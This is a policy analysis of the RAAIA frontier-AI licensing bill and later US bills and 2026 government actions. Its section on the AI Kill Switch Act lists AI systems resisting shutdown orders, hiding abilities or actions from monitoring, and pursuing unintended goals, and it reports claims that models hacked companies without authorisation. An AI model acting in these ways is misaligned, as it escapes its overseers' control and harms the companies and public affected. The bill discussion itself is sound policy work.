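Under RAAIA, felonies would carry prison terms of 10 to 25 years, and misdemeanours six months to a year, with fines. The table pairs each felony Mowshowitz lists with the nearest misdemeanour.

| Felony | Nearest misdemeanour |
|---|---|
| Training a system after the agency has refused a permit | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit |
| Knowingly making false statements in an application | Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application |
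| Knowingly violating the conditions of a permit | Failing to meet a requirement through recklessness |
| Fraudulently claiming an intention to take safety precautions | Deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny |
| Ignoring an emergency order without taking the steps in one's power to comply | None |

The top row creates a bad incentive, because a developer who expects a refusal and plans to train anyway would do better not to apply. A developer who trains after being refused a permit faces at least ten years, while one who never applies faces at most one. The difference has some logic, since a refusal proves that the developer knew the agency objected, but a sponsor could get the same result by making it a felony to knowingly train without a required permit.

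Mowshowitz also thought that sabotaging a benchmark should be a felony, because a developer who made a model underperform on the monthly tests could avoid the permit system and risk only a year in prison. Jules Robins likewise found some of the punishments too light for violations that could prove pivotal. Chilson, by contrast, objected that trading a single covered chip without the right form would be a crime. Mowshowitz defended the long sentences by arguing that prosecutors would have to prove knowledge or open defiance, and that training a dangerous model in defiance of the rules is serious enough to deserve them. That is persuasive for executives but less so for an engineer who follows an instruction knowing that it breaks a permit condition, though Mowshowitz hoped that prosecutors would focus on more senior people.

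### Civil liability and whistleblowers

People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer, and so could the government. Developers would owe a duty of care and would also face strict liability, which applies even if they were not careless. Courts could add punitive damages. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one responsible party. If criminals used a model in an attack that cost $2 billion, and a court found the developer 20% responsible, the developer could have to pay all $2 billion instead of $400 million, since the criminals are unlikely to have the rest.

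Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the system was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misalignment. Mowshowitz supported strict liability in principle but suspected that this version went too far. The main exception is for "bona fide error". In American debt-collection law, defendants who use this defence must show that they had reasonable procedures for avoiding the error. If courts read this exception the same way, developers with good procedures would escape much of the strict liability, and lawsuits would again depend on how careful they had been.

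CAIP's announcement, which Mowshowitz reprints, promised protection for whistleblowers who report "concerns or violations". The word "concerns" could extend that protection to employees whose employer has broken no rule. Bullock argues that a law should protect such employees when they warn the government of a serious danger, because legal AI development could still threaten the public. The draft Great American AI Act would protect only reports of violations of federal law. California, where most of the relevant employees live, already protects those reports under state law.

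### Who could declare an emergency

According to Mowshowitz, the President could declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk. The emergency could last up to a year, or longer if Congress approved. During that time, the government could suspend permits, halt work on frontier AI, require safety precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware and impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the act that "the Administrator deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk. Chilson adds that the Administrator could then destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

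The Administrator would also have some power to act before any declaration. Chilson wrote that the Administrator alone could shut down the entire frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe replied that the emergency powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, which concedes that the Administrator could act before then. Both figures could be accurate if an order may run for six months but needs the President's approval after two. At $2 per chip-hour, six idle months would cost a laboratory with 100,000 rented chips nearly $880 million, about three times as much as two idle months.

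Chilson called these powers "dictatorial", but the bill limits the length of an emergency more strictly than existing law does. RAAIA's emergency would end after a year unless Congress acted. Under the National Emergencies Act, a President can renew an emergency every year without asking Congress, and President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran has lasted for decades. The bill is weaker on remedies for a company that the government shuts down by mistake, as none of the three accounts mentions compensation or court review of emergency orders. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but in United States v. Caltex (1952) the Supreme Court denied full compensation to oil companies whose depots the Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. A government that deleted a model's weights to prevent a disaster would rely on that precedent. CAIP's rewritten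 bill of 2025 has a rule on compensation.

Mowshowitz admitted to hating states of emergency, but asked what critics would have a President do about a project that posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Mowshowitz argued that a President already has the power in practice to stop such a project, and that this power should be stated openly in law. The legal basis for using it without such a law is weak. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back because no statute allowed the seizure.

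### The export-control order of June 2026

Two years later, a President faced a question like Mowshowitz's. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive* (2026).

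The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. It described the weaknesses as minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the order's most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often done this for chip exports to China, but never on this scale.

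The episode supports Mowshowitz's belief that a President who wants to stop an AI system will find some way to do it. It also shows that the available tool, an export control, was a poor one. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic shut off everyone. The order would not have stopped American employees from training a more dangerous successor or running the existing models inside the company. Bullock described it as a de facto licensing regime, improvised on legally questionable authority and without due process for the company. The 2018 law also exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review of agency action.

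RAAIA would have given the government a better tool, since its emergency powers extend to training, but it might not have made the decision any more open. The order lasted 18 days, and according to Green-Lowe, the Administrator could have acted for up to two months without the President's approval. The same administration would also have chosen when to use much wider powers. Just Security notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, months after the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. A public declaration would make such targeting easier to see, but an order this short would not have needed one.

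### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a narrower emergency power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

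The Secretary could act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

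The response would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights, whereas RAAIA, by Chilson's account, would let the government destroy software. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply in five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Orders would have no expiry date, and defying one could bring a penalty of $20 million a day but no prison term.

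This is a clearer process than the one Anthropic met in June, but it probably would not have covered that case, because the act requires an incident that has already happened and the government's reported concern was a set of methods for defeating safeguards. The act also would not cover training runs or any company that earns less than $500 million a year from such models, so a laboratory with a very powerful system but no sales would be exempt. Rep. Ted Lieu pressed for passage in August because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A power that begins after the first incident could still limit the damage from such hacks. But CAIP wrote RAAIA for disasters that might leave no chance to respond afterwards. Only a power to act on a risk would help with those, and the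 FRONTIER Act of the same day also contains one.

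## How the proposal was received and how later bills differ

### Reactions in 2024

Most of the reactions that Mowshowitz gathered in April 2024 were hostile. Mowshowitz had learned of the bill from Will Duffield's complaint that it was unconstitutional, and publicly asked others to read the text, but only Jules Robins volunteered. Neil Chilson, who later made the argument in Reason, called RAAIA the most authoritarian technology legislation of his policy career. He thought it should "SLAM the Overton window shut", referring to the range of policies that politicians can support without looking extreme. Robins hoped that a complete draft would instead make strict regulation easier to discuss, but was not confident that Congress would use it.

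The commentator Jeremiah Johnson dismissed the bill as abject incompetence that would only hurt the cause of regulating AI. Mowshowitz suspected that this was an attempt to make the bill fail by announcing that it already had. To test the charge of incompetence, Mowshowitz gave the text, without revealing any opinion of it, to an acquaintance who had quietly succeeded in unrelated political causes. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1". One anonymous acquaintance's view is only weak evidence against the charge, but committee lawyers could easily fix errors like the wrong cross-references in section 6. The bill could still hurt the cause of regulation, as Johnson claimed, because even a competent bill can frighten off legislators who would have accepted a smaller one.

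Mowshowitz considered the bill serious and thoughtful but thought it asked for too much too soon. Mowshowitz identified eleven core ideas in the bill and strongly supported seven of them, including the monitoring of chips and training runs, permits for dangerous models, and criminal penalties for people who knowingly defy the rules. Mowshowitz had doubts about the agency's broad discretion, the emergency powers, the severity of the civil liability and the choice to create a new agency. Mowshowitz wrote that the "price" seemed "perhaps too high too fast", citing the 10^24 threshold as an example, and that the bill avoided naming many others by leaving them to the agency.

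It is hard to satisfy both of those complaints at once. If CAIP had written more of the numbers into the statute, companies would have known what they faced, but Congress would have had to correct every figure that became as outdated as the 80% benchmark limit. A less burdensome bill would not have won over everyone either. Mowshowitz expected the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researchers Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun to oppose any effective version, and thought that anyone who saw little catastrophic risk in future AI should do the same.

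### A new agency or an existing department

The acquaintance objected mainly to creating a new agency, because an existing department already has offices, lawyers, investigators and managers who know how to run a licensing programme. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but thought a new body might form its own culture, move faster and attract better people, and left the question open.

New regulators can be slow to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later with staff from the existing bank regulators. It had no director until President Obama made a recess appointment in January 2012, and until then it could not use its new powers over payday lenders and other companies that aren't banks. On that timetable, FAISA would have missed its twelve-month deadline for defining extremely high-concern systems.

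The Commerce Department is the obvious alternative to a new agency. Its Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses exports of advanced chips and has its own criminal investigators, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. But the department also exists to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly promoted nuclear power while regulating its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974 because critics thought it favoured the industry. The risk of such favouritism is a good reason to want a separate body. Recruitment is a weaker reason, because Congress could give an office inside Commerce the same hiring exemptions and 150% pay that RAAIA offers.

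Giving the work to an existing department doesn't guarantee a quick start either. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, assigned it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), this official would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and a licensing system for private testers. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. RAAIA was more realistic, since it gave FAISA special hiring powers and more time. An existing department has the greatest head start on work similar to what its staff already do, such as tracking chips, and a much smaller one on deciding whether a company may train a particular model.

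### Other countries

Another complaint is that the bill has no plan for AI developed abroad. Of the provisions Mowshowitz describes, the one that deals most directly with other countries is the deployment factor about barriers to use in places without adequate AI safety laws. Mowshowitz objected that a developer with adequate precautions should be able to serve users anywhere. Hardly any country had such laws in April 2024, so a strict Administrator could have used the factor to keep American models out of most foreign markets.

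RAAIA would restrict American exports without affecting foreign training. A Chinese laboratory could train a model that FAISA would have refused to permit, and an American company could try moving its training to an overseas data centre, though the chip registry might reveal the shipment of chips. An emergency moratorium would stop American developers but not their foreign rivals. Gladstone's action plan also dealt with international law, but RAAIA corresponds only to the plan's recommendations for Congress.

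CAIP could reasonably have answered that American companies led the field in 2024 and designed nearly all the important chips, so a domestic law would have covered most frontier AI development. That answer weakens as foreign laboratories catch up, and a long American pause would help them do so.

### CAIP's 2025 rewrite

CAIP released a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), on 29 April 2025. In its announcement, the Center for AI Policy (2025) describes a new Frontier AI Administration that would rely on private audits. Independent auditors would certify that a system has sufficient safeguards against catastrophe. The agency would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

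This would ease FAISA's staffing problem, because auditing firms can pay market salaries and the agency would need fewer of the scarce experts on frontier models. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in financial accounting, a strict auditor may lose customers. The agency's review would guard against this only if it kept enough experts to recognise a bad audit. RAIA would also set up a team of government experts to track AI developments, which might help.

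RAIA would exempt narrow systems and developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. The hypothetical startup described earlier, with 480 chips at $2 an hour for six months, would spend about $4.2 million on a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would not have to deal with the agency. At the same rate, $1 billion would buy about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, 700 times RAAIA's lowest threshold. The spending exemption largely meets the objection that RAAIA's requirements were too heavy for small developers.

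The exemption would also cover a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost under $6 million. CAIP's wording seems to refer to everything a developer spends on training, so the exemption would not cover a large laboratory's cheaper models, but it would cover a small company that had found a better method. RAAIA's monthly benchmark tests offered a way to discover such a model if its training exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

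The only permits mentioned in RAIA's announcement are for deployment. The announcement also includes minimum standards for data centres, covering physical security, cybersecurity and checks of customers' identities. If RAIA requires no permit for training, it lacks RAAIA's safeguard against dangerous models that a company uses only internally.

The rewrite would also compensate "innocent parties" after the government intervenes in an emergency. Compensation would make a mistaken order less ruinous for the company, but the prospect of paying it might make officials hesitate when they need to act quickly. Much would depend on who counts as innocent, because a developer could follow every rule and still build the model that caused the emergency.

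The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) conceded that RAIA was "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but called it something like the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". It cited strong bipartisan majorities in favour of tougher rules, as well as surveys in which leading computer scientists took the risks seriously. Such surveys show concern about AI but are weak evidence of support for any particular licensing scheme. CAIP had an action plan of three "bite-sized" policies for offices that found RAIA too ambitious. It also invited them to use any part of the model bill and did not insist on credit.

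CAIP was short of money by then. In May 2025 Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations and warned that the group would have to shut down without them.

### The federal bills of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress by December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

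Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the oldest bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with four colleagues. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. The July version would have overridden some state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

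Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline on 19 November. The table compares the three with CAIP's two model bills.

| Bill | Where the regulator sits | Approval before release | Who tests | What the government could stop |
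|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA (2024) | New agency, FAISA | Yes, and also before training | Developers; private evaluators advising FAISA's panels | Training, deployment and use of hardware; all frontier work in an emergency |
| RAIA (2025) | New Frontier AI Administration | Yes | Independent private auditors | Deployment without a permit; further powers in an emergency |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Commerce | No | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models |
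| MONITOR | Commerce | Yes | Independent verification organisations | Release without approval; dangerous models |
| SAFE AI | Commerce | No licence, but models must pass through testing and meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Release of dangerous models; growth in capabilities beyond set bounds |

The sponsors of all three bills preferred an existing department to an agency like FAISA. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, went further than CAIP. His September proposal would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

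MONITOR is the closest of the three to RAAIA because a developer would need permission to release a model. SAFE AI would instead let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff. An overworked office would delay models that need its approval, which hurts developers, but it may let a dangerous model through if it has to step in to block it. CAIP chose permits because it feared releasing a dangerous model far more than it feared delays.

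SAFE AI has the most direct form of testing, with government evaluators working inside the companies. They would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a powerful system to itself. The evaluators would need much the same rare skills as FAISA's staff, and they may come to share the point of view of the engineers they work beside every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, has limited how long they stay at one site for this reason. FRONTIER and MONITOR, like RAIA, avoid some of the hiring problem by using outside organisations, but those testers might be lenient. FRONTIER's testers would also have no binding federal safety standards to apply.

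SAFE AI goes further than RAAIA's ordinary permits in limiting the pace of AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities or the inputs to development grow. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A RAAIA training permit would fix one project's computing budget and schedule, but a company with many permits could still advance very quickly.

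The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt models, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the emergency authority as a targeted power for serious and immediate danger. It lists civil penalties, whereas RAAIA has both civil penalties and long prison terms.

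There is no clear sign that RAAIA influenced any of these bills. Borrowing would be hard to trace because CAIP was willing to go without credit. The resemblances prove little, since the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had proposed licensing and an oversight body before CAIP published its text. Beyer attributed the urgency of SAFE AI to recent AI incidents and a growing number of expert warnings.

### Licensing without a statute

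By late 2026, companies were no longer free to release what they liked, even without a law like RAAIA. Much of the argument in 2024 had assumed they would remain free without one. In June, the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal rules for frontier AI. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

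In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework for it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They describe MONITOR as effectively formalising the administration's current approach.

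This weakens the objection that a licensing law would give officials a new power to favour some companies over others, since they can already do so with fewer constraints. Someone who thinks the current practice is unlawful may still prefer ending it to passing a statute, which would make licensing permanent and, in RAAIA's case, add prison terms. A statute would restrain officials only if it replaced the informal system. Unless Congress barred officials from using export controls or private requests to hold back approved models, a company could get a permit and still be unable to release its model.
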